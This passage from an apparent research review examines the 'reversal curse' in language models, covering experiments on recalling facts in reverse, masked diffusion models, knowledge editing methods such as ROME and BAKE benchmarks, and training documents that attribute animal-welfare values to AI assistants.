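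Even the successful models didn't seem to store a single fact that they could use in either direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the network's internal activity differed greatly when it used the same fact forwards and backwards. In the left-to-right model, a linear classifier given the difference in activity between two facts couldn't tell whether they were a fact and its reverse or two unrelated facts. There may be a nonlinear connection that the classifier couldn't detect, but it looks as though the model had learned the two directions separately. For AI assistants, that would mean the forward and reverse links have to be trained separately, and we couldn't assume that strengthening one would strengthen the other.

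### Word order or missing logic

The reversal curse has another possible explanation. A model that learns "Edward is the father of Noah" may fail to name Noah's father because of the order of the names, or because it hasn't learned how "father" and "son" are related. Most experiments can't distinguish between these two causes, but *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that can.

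They trained small models from scratch on paragraphs about invented people, whose relationships included father and son, husband and wife, and friend. For most of the people, the text stated each relationship from both sides, so a model could learn that a father's counterpart is a son. For the people in the test, it stated the relationship from one side only. The trick was to ask questions in which the order of the names and the need for logic varied separately. If the training text says that Edward is the father of Noah, there are four possibilities:

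| Question | Order of names | Needs the link between father and son? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edward is the father of who? | As in training | No | High |
| Who is the son of Edward? | As in training | Yes | High |
| Who is the father of Noah? | Reversed | No | Much lower |
| Noah is the son of who? | Reversed | Yes | Much lower |

With suitable training, the models answered more than 95% of questions like the second one, although they had never read that Noah was Edward's son. They did much worse on the third, even though it uses the same word as the training text. Friendship gave the same pattern, and it is the clearest case because "friend" is its own inverse, so faulty logic can't explain the errors.

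The same models also learned people's jobs from sentences in both orders ("chef is the job of..." as well as "...works as a chef"). For these facts, the gap between forward and reverse questions almost disappeared. It was also nearly absent in a diffusion model, which doesn't have to generate text from left to right. Zhu, Liu and colleagues conclude that reversal failures come mainly from the left-to-right order rather than from a failure to understand inverse relations.

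Their experiment was limited to small models and sentences from a handful of templates, and the researchers didn't repeat the comparison between forward and reverse questions in a model with ordinary pretraining. The models also needed enough examples to learn the relations. When the researchers asked about people who appeared only in the prompt, accuracy in completing the inverse statement stayed near zero until the training set passed about 2,000 groups of people, and then rose steeply. Still, the result fits the explanation based on the loss and is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models simply lacked the logic.

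It also means that Brazilek and Tidmarsh's one-way claim depends on the word order in their documents, and longer documents seldom keep to one order. Berglund and colleagues point out that an article may say that Tereshkova was the first woman in space and begin the next sentence with "As the first woman in space", followed by her name. A document about compassionate machines could easily say that concern for birds and insects is typical of AI systems, and that sentence would train the model to make the prediction that the footnote rules out.

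### The comparison with people

People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet, but they don't fail completely. Chartier and Fagot (2022), in *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)*, describe experiments from the 1950s and 1960s in which people learned pairs of words in one order and could then recall the first word from the second. Psychologists disagreed about whether the two directions were equally strong. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, note that nearly all such demonstrations had accidentally trained the backward pairing or shown both items at the same time. They removed both flaws and still found that people learned the pairs in both directions. Their volunteers were matching arbitrary items, though, which isn't much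 like reading a fact in a newspaper. A co-author of the reversal curse paper guesses in the online discussion that people learn in one direction too, and make up for it by rehearsing, as when someone learning Spanish repeats "casa, house, casa, house". A model gets this practice in the reverse direction only if its training text includes it.

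## When models can use a fact in reverse

Different writers put the same fact in different orders, so ordinary web text trains models on some facts in both directions. Recent models can therefore answer many reverse questions, though usually fewer than direct ones.

### Recall and recognition in recent models

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links two things, and the direct question asks for the one the article mentions second. If an article states that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the direct question gives the band and asks for the venue, while the reverse question gives the venue and asks for the band.

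The researchers checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article, cut off just before the venue, and having it either continue the text or answer a question about what came next. They sampled eight answers each time and counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable answers were right. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse.

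On multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers of the same type as the right one, models did no worse on reverse questions than on forward ones, and nine models did better.

The gap also narrowed when the models could think, meaning generate intermediate text, before answering. Thinking raised GPT-5's recall by 12 points on direct questions and by 19 on reverse ones, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. Models designed for thinking also became more consistent in their correct answers, which suggests that thinking didn't just make the answers more varied and so make it more likely that one of the eight was right. In those models, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall without it, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

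Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. On this view, a model has stored the association in both directions but can't always recall it in one of them.

That doesn't follow for a fact that a model has read in only one order, though it may be true of most facts in Wikipedia. The researchers classified their questions by the order of mention in a single article. GPT-5 could have learned its reverse answers from other pages, such as a page about the Boardwalk that mentions the venue before Oasis.

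Left-to-right models still fail to reverse facts when researchers control the order in which those facts appear in training. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned three such models on facts in one order, such as parents followed by their children. The newest, Qwen 3.5, scored between 81% and 100% in the trained direction and at most 3% in reverse. Qwen 3.5 is a reasoning model, but the test limited its answers to 32 tokens, leaving almost no room for reasoning. Neither experiment shows whether reasoning helps a model reverse a fact it was trained on in only one order.

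### Recognition through the forward link

A model could also pass a multiple-choice test without any reverse link. If Oasis is one of the options, the model can start from the band and check whether its first gig was at the Boardwalk, which requires only the direction it learned.

Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, turned this into a method. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on real parents and children. Given the words "[parent]'s child is", the models produced a correct name only 0.4% to 2.4% of the time. The researchers then supplied 64 possible names, including the right one, and reversed the question. For each name c, they measured how probable the parent's name p was as a continuation of "c's parent is", and chose the name with the highest score:

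$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\ \log P(p \mid c\text{'s parent is})$$

With the scores averaged over the four models, this picked out a correct child 87.9% of the time.

By Bayes' rule, an ideal reasoner would rank the names the same way in either direction after correcting for how common each name is, but the models didn't. When Seo and Lim scored each child's name as a continuation of "[parent]'s child is", with the same correction, accuracy was 73.4%. Shared surnames helped both methods. Among the 228 pairs with different surnames, accuracy was 73% and 44%.

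Guessing would give about 2%, so even 44% means the models had some reverse link, although their written answers almost never showed it. But these were real families, and the training data may have described them in both orders. For Berglund and colleagues' invented people, whom the training data described in one order only, even the models' probabilities showed no reverse link.

The direction that works better seems to depend on whether the parent or the child is famous. In Seo and Lim's main set of pairs, drawn from Wikidata, every child had an English Wikipedia article, and sentences that began with the child scored better. In 1,024 other pairs they collected, only the parent had an article, and sentences that began with the parent scored better. They suggest that text about a notable person tends to make that person the subject. By the same reasoning, most sentences about AI assistants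 probably begin with the assistant, which trains the forward link.

This complicates the warehouse test. Asking whether the agent is an AI puts "AI" in the prompt, so a model with only the forward link could work out how well sparing the chicks fits an AI. It might then answer yes even if it wouldn't predict an AI from the story alone. Comparing the two versions of the story rules out a general bias towards answering "AI", but it doesn't show whether the model has a reverse link or is using the forward link in this way.

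### Stored facts that a question can't reach

Recall can fail for reasons unrelated to order. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught a small model invented capitals in sentences like "The capital of X is Y". It could complete that sentence for nearly every country, but it got none right when the prompt was a list item, "- Capital of X:". A second model was taught these capitals in the same way, but had earlier seen other countries' capitals in five formats. It got 97.7% of the list items right.

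The first model had still stored the facts. The researchers copied its internal state from just before the answer in the sentence that worked and inserted it at the same point in the list item, which raised accuracy from 0% to 96%. So a score of zero doesn't show that a fact is missing, which supports Calderon and colleagues' general point.

But both of Jang and colleagues' prompts put the country before the capital, and practice with other facts doesn't help with direction as it does with format. Practice with currencies in the right formats was enough to help a model retrieve capitals. Berglund and colleagues' models and Allen-Zhu and Li's models had seen other facts in both orders, but they still couldn't reverse the facts they had seen in only one.

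### Making the missing name something to predict

The masking experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues show that those models lacked training in predicting the name from the description. Reversal worked only when training sometimes hid the name, so that the model had to make that prediction.

On the fictional celebrities, a left-to-right model succeeded 45% of the time and one that reads in both directions succeeded 86% of the time. These rates also depended partly on the rest of the data, because half of the celebrities appeared in both orders. On comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the two models succeeded only 17% and 60% of the time.

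Learning to predict the name is necessary for using a fact in reverse, but it isn't always enough. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models from scratch on a simple artificial language and varied which parts of each fact they hid. The left-to-right model could reverse at least some facts if training sometimes hid the first item. The model that reads in both directions reversed facts reliably only when training hid both items.

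Their evidence for separate storage included a large difference in internal activity between a fact and its reverse. In the model that reads both ways, this difference was much larger than the one between masked and unmasked versions of the same fact.

A model's activity will inevitably differ somewhat between a fact and its reverse, because the researchers measured it at the point where the model produces its answer, and the two have different answers. They used the linear classifier to test whether reversing a fact changes the activity in a consistent way. In some networks, for example, the change from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the change from "woman" to "queen". The classifier found no consistent change in the left-to-right model, and in the model that reads both ways it mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same subject.

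When training never hid the name, the model could learn the forward direction without improving at all in reverse. This is still the best evidence that the model stores the two directions separately, because the result would be strange if both drew on one stored fact.

### Reversed training text

The direct remedy is to also train the model on the reversed fact. Lampinen and colleagues used a language model to write the reversals. They gave it examples, such as inferring "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax", and asked it for similar inferences from each training sentence. They then fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the original and new sentences together. This raised reversal accuracy on the fictional celebrities from near zero to almost the level the model reached with all the facts in its prompt.

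The model that writes the new sentences has the original in its prompt, where reversal is easy. Further training then puts the result into the weights. Without the new sentences, the fine-tuned model always favored names it had been trained to produce, whatever description it was given.

Seo and Lim obtained a similar result with a model they trained on 1,500 parent-child pairs. When its training included the correct reverse answers, it named the right child 92% of the time. They tested it on the same pairs, so the result shows that a model can learn the missing direction but doesn't show whether it can generalise to new families.

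Coda-Forno and colleagues warn that adding reversed text can distort the statistics of the language or require people to write paraphrases by hand. Lampinen and colleagues' method doesn't need handwritten paraphrases, but someone still has to make sure the reversals are valid. "Zax are shorter than trillips" follows from the original sentence, but "AI assistants are kind" doesn't imply "kind speakers are AI assistants".

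### Why masked diffusion models do better

A masked diffusion model learns to fill in words randomly blanked out of text, so a sentence that gives a name and then a description can train it to predict the name from the description. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two such models, LLaDA and Dream, on facts about parents and children stated in only one order. The two models answered between 44% and 54% of the reverse questions correctly, compared with at most 16% for the left-to-right models.

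This still leaves something to explain. The model has learned to fill a blank before the description, and the reverse question puts the blank after it. In a simplified one-layer model, Jeon and colleagues show that both cases use some of the same weights. If the title of Daphne Barrington's film is visible at position j, it adds the following amount to the score of her name at a blank in position i:

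$$\alpha_{i,j}\; Y_{\text{name},\,\text{title}}$$

Y measures how strongly the title counts as evidence for the name, and α is the attention that the blank gives to the title. In most modern designs, position affects α but not Y. Training with the blank before the title increases Y, which can also help the model fill a blank after the title, as long as α isn't too small.

One test of this explanation varied only how a one-layer model represents position, using sequences of ten tokens. Reverse accuracy was 43% with RoPE, the scheme in most current language models, and almost 100% with ALiBi, which only adjusts attention according to distance. When the model instead added position to each word's representation, so that Y's representation depended on where it appeared, accuracy fell to about 12%. A one-layer left-to-right model scored 0%.

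The shared weight lets the model use the title as evidence for the name, wherever the two appear, but using the name as evidence for the title depends on a different weight. Jeon and colleagues' account is therefore compatible with the two directions being stored separately.

Diffusion models aren't immune, however. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", followed by questions and answers in the same direction. It then scored as follows:

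| Question | What the model has to produce | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | Parent, as in training | 92% |
| Whose child is A? | Parent, as in training | 24% |
| Who is B's child? | Child, reversed | 47% |
| Whose parent is B? | Child, reversed | 25% |

Rewording a question without changing its direction hurt performance as much as reversing the fact, so part of the apparent reversal failure here comes from unfamiliar questions. About 27% of the errors came from mishandling names made up of several tokens, which the model can fill in piece by piece. When He and colleagues trained the model on questions that gave the parent and asked for the child, it answered "Who is B's child?" correctly 95% of the time.

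Seo and Lim found even less benefit from masking. They converted a left-to-right model into a masked diffusion model and trained it to predict words in any order, but it could still name a parent's child less than 2% of the time. The effects of its earlier left-to-right training may have persisted. Jeon and colleagues suggest the same explanation for why Dream, another converted model, performed well less consistently than LLaDA.

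### The identity bridge

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a way to get models to use some facts in reverse without training them on the reversed versions. "Identity" in the title refers to a mathematical function that returns its input, not to AI identity.

They made up 100 married couples and fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on three kinds of question about each:

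| Training question | Answer | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob | 6 |
| The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice | 1 |
| The name of Bob is? | Bob | 1 |

The model correctly answered about 50% of test questions like "The wife of Bob is?", compared with 0% after training on the forward fact alone. None of the training questions required the model to get from Bob to Alice.

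The extra questions work by making "Alice's husband" and "Bob" look like two labels for the same person. Both have the name Bob, and the model has learned that one of them has a wife called Alice, so it tends to give the other the same wife. Ma and colleagues compare this to learning that one person lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and then concluding that Mike, who also lives in Japan, speaks Japanese too. The wording of the questions matters a great deal, as the model never learned to reverse the fact when given the more obvious question, "The name of Alice is? Alice".

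They also prove that the bridge works in a one-layer model, where training favours weights with a small nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size. A toy version with only two names shows the idea. Let the rows stand for the name the model reads (Alice, then Bob) and the columns for the name it produces, in the same order:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} a & f \\ r & b \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|W\|_*^2 = a^2 + f^2 + r^2 + b^2 + 2\,|ab - fr|$$

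Here f is the forward link from Alice to Bob and r is the reverse link. If training only requires f = 1, the smallest matrix has zeros everywhere else, so r = 0. The bridge also requires a = 1 and b = 1. With r = 0 the squared norm would then be 5, but with r = 1 it is 4, so the reverse link makes the matrix smaller. (In the full model, the words "husband" and "wife" help select which name to produce.)

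The effect is fragile in real models. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but only 10% when they were three tokens long. The model also tends to learn a shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob. When Seo and Lim tried an identity bridge on real parents and children, a model with 8 billion parameters named the right child only 1.3% of the time.

A developer is unlikely to create this exact recipe by accident, but value training has a closer parallel to the inference about Mike. Documents might describe many individual systems that are AIs and care about animals. A model that then learns of another agent that cares about animals might conclude that it is an AI too, even though no sentence in the documents put the value before the word "AI". Ma and colleagues didn't test this kind of inference about values.

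### Facts with a lot of company

Lampinen and colleagues found another partial exception. They built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects based on the real world, replaced the words with invented ones, and described the hierarchy in 2,200 short articles. In a typical test, the model had to infer "abmes include gruds" from "gruds are a type of abmes". Fine-tuning on the articles alone produced more correct reversals than chance would explain, but putting the articles in the prompt worked much better.

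The researchers suggest that related facts can also help a model use a fact in reverse. A model that has read "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, which are associated with birds. Documents about AI assistants are more like these articles than like a list of unrelated celebrities, since they describe how the systems work and behave, and pretraining adds a great deal more about AI. Value training might therefore create a weak reverse link through association, even if every sentence puts the assistant first. But the test compared the probabilities of answers that the researchers supplied, so it doesn't show that a model would produce such an answer unaided.

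These indirect routes are too unreliable to depend on when designing training data. A model reliably learns an association in the direction it is trained to predict, so to teach it to get from a description to a name, the training text should put the description before the name.

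## What knowledge editing shows about direction

Researchers can also change what a model knows by calculating a small change to its weights, without training it on new documents. This method, called knowledge editing, is useful for studying direction because the researchers know exactly which association they changed.

### How an edit works

Each transformer layer has an attention mechanism, which carries information from earlier words to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each position separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated which of these parts store a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject so that the model could no longer produce the answer. Then they restored the network's internal activity one piece at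 a time to see which pieces brought the answer back.

Activity just before the answer mattered, as expected, but activity in the middle layers at the last token of the subject unexpectedly mattered too. Restoring a feed-forward network's output there raised the probability of the answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for restoring attention output.

Meng and colleagues therefore treat the second weight matrix in a feed-forward network, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of numbers that enters W once the model has read the subject. The value Wk is the list that comes out, which carries information about the subject to later layers. Their editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), attaches a new value v\* to one subject's key k\* and disturbs the other stored values as little as possible:

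$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here Ŵ is the edited matrix, and v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the new value and the old one. C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia, and using it keeps the change small along directions that are common in ordinary text. The change has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. ROME computes k\* by averaging the subject's key over several short random texts placed before the subject. It finds v\* by searching for a value that makes the model produce the new answer, with little effect on how the model continues "[subject] is a".

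Multiplying the edited matrix by any other key k shows how much of the edit that key picks up:

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \alpha(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

For the edited key, α is 1. For a key that has little in common with it, α is close to 0.

### One edited fact, asked both ways

Suppose an editor changes "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England". In a toy version, the key for Paris is (1, 0), the key for England is (0.1, 1), and C has no effect. The value is simply a score for each possible answer:

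| Answer | Paris, before | Paris, after | England, before | England, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| England | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0.1 |
| London | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

After the edit, the model outputs "England" when asked which country Paris is the capital of. It still outputs "London" when asked for the capital of England, because that question produces the key for England, and only a tenth of the edit applies to that key.

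A bigger overlap between the keys wouldn't help the model answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of England. The edit raises the score for "England" and lowers the score for "France", so if it applied in full to that question, the model would become more likely to answer that the capital of England is England. Teaching the reverse takes a second edit, with England as the key and a value that leads to Paris.

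Similarly, an edit that attached concern for animals to the key for "AI assistant" would barely change what the model retrieves when it reads that an agent spared some chicks.

### Forward and reverse scores

Ma, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing*, tested editors in both directions with a benchmark called BAKE. They took facts from Wikidata and kept only edits whose original reverse answer the model already knew. For the 4,694 edits with a single correct reverse answer, they asked both an open question ("What is the capital of England?") and a yes-or-no question ("Whether the capital of England is Paris?"). The score for open questions, which the paper now calls reverse generalisation, is

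$$\text{reverse score} = \text{share of edits for which } P(s \mid q) > P(s^{*} \mid q)$$

where q is the reverse question, s is the answer that follows from the edit (Paris), and s\* is the original answer (London). The forward score makes the same comparison in the direction of the edit. On LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, the editors scored as follows:

| Editor | How it changes the model | Forward | Reverse, open | Reverse, yes or no |
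|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Ordinary training on the new fact | 97.7% | 0.2% | 8.2% |
| MEND | A second network calculates the change | 91.1% | 0.5% | 9.8% |
| KN | Alters neurons associated with the fact | 46.6% | 12.7% | 36.7% |
| MEMIT | Writes keys and values in several layers | 99.9% | 0.1% | 30.1% |
| ROME | Writes one key and value | 99.7% | 0.3% | 40.8% |
| BIRD | ROME with a bidirectional objective | 99.9% | 0.3% | 42.7% |

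KN performed worse than its 12.7% suggests. More than half of its forward edits failed, and it lowered the probability of the right answer in the reverse direction. It scored higher mainly because it narrowed the gap between the two answers.

The open-question score could miss a weak link, because Paris has to become more likely than an answer the model knew well. Ma, Gu and colleagues therefore also checked the average probability of the right reverse answer, which stayed the same or fell. As in Berglund and colleagues' tests with invented people, there was no sign of even a weak link.

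The yes-or-no scores are much higher, but the question mentions Paris, so the model may be recognising the fact through the forward link. An edit might also make a model more likely to answer yes in general.

BIRD tries to make edits work in reverse too. It assumes that relations work like addition, so the model's representation of "Paris" plus that of "is the capital of" should be close to its representation of "England". BIRD adds this condition and its reverse to ROME's search for v\*, along with conditions that weaken the old fact. This raised the yes-or-no score on LLaMA-2 by about 2 percentage points and barely changed the open-question score. On GPT-2 XL, the open-question score fell from 3.4% to 2.9%. BIRD probably helps so little because it still stores the result under the subject's key, which the reverse question doesn't supply.

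The 2026 version of the paper drops BIRD and tests newer models and editors. On LLaMA-3, AlphaEdit, a 2025 editor, scored 98.45% in the forward direction and 0.88% on open reverse questions. IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights, scored 51.78% in reverse.

### Moving something into a category

"AI assistant" is the name of a category, so edits to categories are a closer comparison than edits to capitals. In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) moved familiar things into new categories and checked whether their properties changed to match. For example, a model that learns that a cobra is a kind of dog should infer that cobras bark and play fetch. The benchmark has 976 such edits, none of which mention the properties, and tests them with multiple-choice questions.

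Powell and colleagues edited LLaMA-2 by fine-tuning, with ROME, and by adding "Imagine that a cobra was a kind of dog" to the prompt. They gave 19 people the same kind of questions:

| | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the new category | 98% | 78% | 100% | – |
| Right on properties that should change | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Right on properties that should stay the same | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

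Guessing would score about 25%. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to repeat that a cobra is a dog, but the model did no better than chance at giving cobras the properties that distinguish dogs. ROME did better but was only half as accurate as people.

TAXI changes the category and tests the properties, which is the forward link. These results suggest that if a developer told a model that a newly named system was an AI assistant, the model might apply only some of what it knows about assistants to that system. A test of the reverse link would edit in the properties, for instance that labradors moo and give milk, and check whether the model now classifies labradors as cows.

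*Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (2023) comes closer to that test. It uses an editor called REMEDI to add a single property to a model's representation of an everyday thing. After an edit made olives metal, the model gave a higher probability to "olives are inedible". Across the dataset, properties that tend to go with the added one ended up more probable than unrelated properties or the thing's original ones. A model can therefore get from one trait to others that usually accompany it. If being an AI usually accompanied some value, adding that value might also raise the probability of being an AI. However, the researchers tested properties of things like olives and aeroplanes, not the identity of a speaker.

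### Changing what a category means

Another way to edit a category is to change its definition. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConceptEdit, a benchmark that gives each of 452 categories the definition of a different one. For example, if "publisher" is redefined as a very tall building, Victoria University Press should no longer count as a publisher.

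To check this, Wang and colleagues ask the model whether each known member belongs to the category, before and after the edit. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, their Instance Change metric takes the answer before minus the answer after. A score of 100% means that every old member left the category, 0% means no net change, and a negative score means that the model said yes more often after the edit. These are the scores when the new definition came from a related category:

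| Model | Editor | Accuracy on the new definition | Instance Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | Fine-tuning | 100% | 0.7% |
| LLaMA-2 | ROME | 92.5% | 32.7% |
| LLaMA-2 | MEMIT | 91.2% | 30.8% |
| LLaMA-2 | Prompt | 89.2% | 3.8% |
| Mistral | Fine-tuning | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral | ROME | 96.5% | 10.6% |
| Mistral | MEMIT | 95.2% | 16.8% |
| Mistral | Prompt | 90.2% | 0.4% |

When prompted to define the categories in its own words, the fine-tuned LLaMA-2 wrote 366 definitions that were closer to the new meaning and 71 that were closer to the old one. But it still classified almost all the old members as members.

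How keys and values work may explain this. The edit changes what the model retrieves when it reads "publisher", but "Victoria University Press" has a separate key, whose value may already include "publisher". Wang and colleagues suggest another explanation. When they traced how the model determines whether something is a publisher, attention in roughly the first ten layers mattered most, and ROME doesn't edit attention. Neither account explains why a new definition in the prompt did so little. Perhaps the model relied on what it had already learned about Victoria University Press.

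Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, made many of these edits to one LLaMA-2 model. With ROME, Instance Change was 25% after 20 edits, 12% after 50, 10% after 100 and −9% after 200. They conclude that ROME changes the definition, but the model still recognises the old members as members.

Much of that decline must come from damage to the model, whose score on a mathematics test fell from 75 after 20 edits to 0 after 200. The paper also tests PRUNE, a method that limits the damage. With PRUNE, the model learned 76% of the first 20 definitions, but Instance Change was only 25%, so damage doesn't explain why most old members stayed.

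The 2026 version of BAKE applies its own reverse test to 902 edits of this kind. On LLaMA-2, ROME scored 99.8% in the forward direction and 35.2% on yes-or-no questions in the reverse direction. Ma, Gu and colleagues suggest that a definition is harder to reverse than a fact about a city because the model spreads the definition across many representations.

Instance Change tests something like the contrapositive link, since it measures whether things that don't fit a category's new definition drop out of the category. Suppose a developer redefined "AI assistant" as a system that cares about animals. These results suggest the model might recite the definition and still classify a chatbot that doesn't care about animals as an AI assistant. Instance Change doesn't measure the reverse link, which would show up as new members joining the category, such as skyscrapers becoming publishers.

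Most value documents add one trait to "AI assistant", a category the model has already learned well. This is a much smaller change than redefining the category, so it is less likely to make the model reclassify anything.

### Models that carry an edit back

Some models do apply an edit in reverse. In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on 1,000 invented families. The training data included every relation for half of the families. For the rest, it left out who was whose father or mother, which the models had to work out from facts such as who was whose son. The 27 models differed in their random starting point and in weight decay, a setting that penalises large weights during training. All of them learned the training data perfectly, but those with little weight decay failed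 on the missing facts. With more weight decay, some models still failed, while others got nearly all of the missing facts right.

The successful models represented family relations in a particular way. In their middle layers, a score of the following form could pick out the right relative more than 95% of the time:

$$f_r(s, o) = s^{\top} M_r\, o = o^{\top} M_r^{\top} s$$

Here s and o are the model's representations of two people, and M_r is a matrix for the relation r. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each representation separately. The second half of the equation shows that transposing the matrix (swapping its rows and columns) gives the inverse relation. When Kim and colleagues transposed the matrix for "husband", the result identified wives.

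They then edited 50 marriages in each model, each time giving the woman a different husband. Every model learned the new husband. The models with the bilinear structure also updated who the new husband's wife was and how he was related to the children, while those without it almost never did. Across models, the strength of the structure accounted for about 94% of the variation in how well edits carried over to these related facts (R² = 0.939).

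This is the best evidence against the idea that left-to-right models necessarily store each direction separately. But the conditions were favourable. The ten members of each family shared a surname, so the model had far fewer names to choose from than if it had to name a stranger. The model also had practice producing each father's name, which never appeared in the data as the answer to a question about his child but did appear as the answer to a question about his wife. Kim and colleagues don't know whether large pretrained models represent any of their knowledge this way.

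Even this structure, used correctly, would only take a model from kindness to everyone who is kind, not to AI assistants in particular.

Guo, Mao and Guo examined editing in the masked diffusion models LLaDA and Dream in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (October 2026). In these models, unlike left-to-right ones, the key for a subject can reflect words that come after it. Attention in the first layer adds the wording of the relation to whichever of the two names is visible, and the next few layers use the combination to look up the fact. The key for a fact therefore depends on how the question words the relation and which name it supplies.

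Their editor, Multi-View Edit, starts from one sentence and makes many versions of it. Some hide the new answer, some also hide part of the relation, and some add text around the sentence. For the reverse direction, it shows the new answer and hides the subject. It then finds one value for each direction that works across all that direction's versions. Guo and colleagues tested it on BAKE's open reverse questions, and measured α to see how strongly those questions activated the edit:

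| Edit | LLaDA | Dream | α in LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% | – |
| Forward only | 22.5% | 20.1% | 0.08 |
| Forward and reverse, one version each | 42.0% | 73.0% | 0.56 |
| Forward and reverse, many versions | 63.2% | 83.6% | 0.61 |

(The scores don't start at zero because the unedited models already preferred the "new" answer on about a fifth of the questions.)

A forward edit had no effect on the open questions, even though these models can read in both directions. In another test, where α was 0.03, reverse questions activated the edit only slightly more than prompts about unrelated subjects did. But when Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream on sentences that stated each fact in only one direction, the models could reverse about half of the facts. This is probably because ordinary diffusion training sometimes hides the name, which a forward edit never does.

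The forward edit did raise yes-or-no scores, by 8 percentage points in LLaDA and 14 in Dream, perhaps because those questions mention both names.

### From one edit to thousands of documents

ROME changes a single matrix to store one association under one key. Training on documents changes weights throughout the network, over millions of tokens and many contexts, and the documents rarely stick to one word order. So document training may still create a reverse link even though a forward edit doesn't.

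The fine-tuning results narrow this gap only a little. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of weight updates as document training, and it did worst or nearly worst on most of the LLaMA-2 tests above. But fine-tuning in these tests meant brief training on a single statement, which often had to replace something the model had already learned. Teaching a model that assistants care about animals doesn't require replacing an answer as firmly established as London.

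Editing experiments are most informative about documents that always mention the assistant first. If training on such documents works at all like a forward edit, it will change what the model retrieves when it reads "AI assistant" but have little effect on what it retrieves when it reads about a nest in a warehouse wall.

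## Training documents that tie a value to AI assistants

A knowledge edit changes one association at a time, but a developer who wants an assistant to hold a value may train it on thousands of documents. Those documents can attribute the value to AI assistants or promote it without mentioning AI. Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested whether the choice matters.

### Animal welfare with and without AI

They wrote two templates and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, generate 5,400 documents from each. A program filled the gaps in both templates with random institutions, subjects and lines of reasoning. One template describes research in which empathy for non-human entities emerges in AI systems as a natural result of training them to be helpful, harmless and honest. It also describes these systems as consistently recommending approaches that take welfare into account. The other template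 describes research on the benefits of prioritising welfare and doesn't mention AI. To keep AI out of this version, they discarded any document that contained words such as "AI", "machine learning" or "harmless".

The researchers trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on the two sets. They then tried three kinds of post-training on each:

- supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers
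- reinforcement learning, in which another model scored the answers for general helpfulness
- the same reinforcement learning with a system prompt saying that the assistant's goal is to be helpful, harmless and honest, plus a ready-made first line of reasoning in which it sets out to answer as such an assistant would

They measured compassion with ANIMA, their own benchmark of 26 questions. A typical question is how a city might move a colony of foxes out of a park. A judge model marks each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether it considers the foxes' interests and suggests less harmful methods. A model that refuses to discuss the foxes scores badly.

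The model trained on the AI version was noticeably more compassionate. Both models were trained on extensive text about animal welfare, so the difference suggests that attributing the value to AI systems strengthened the forward link from AI assistants to that value.

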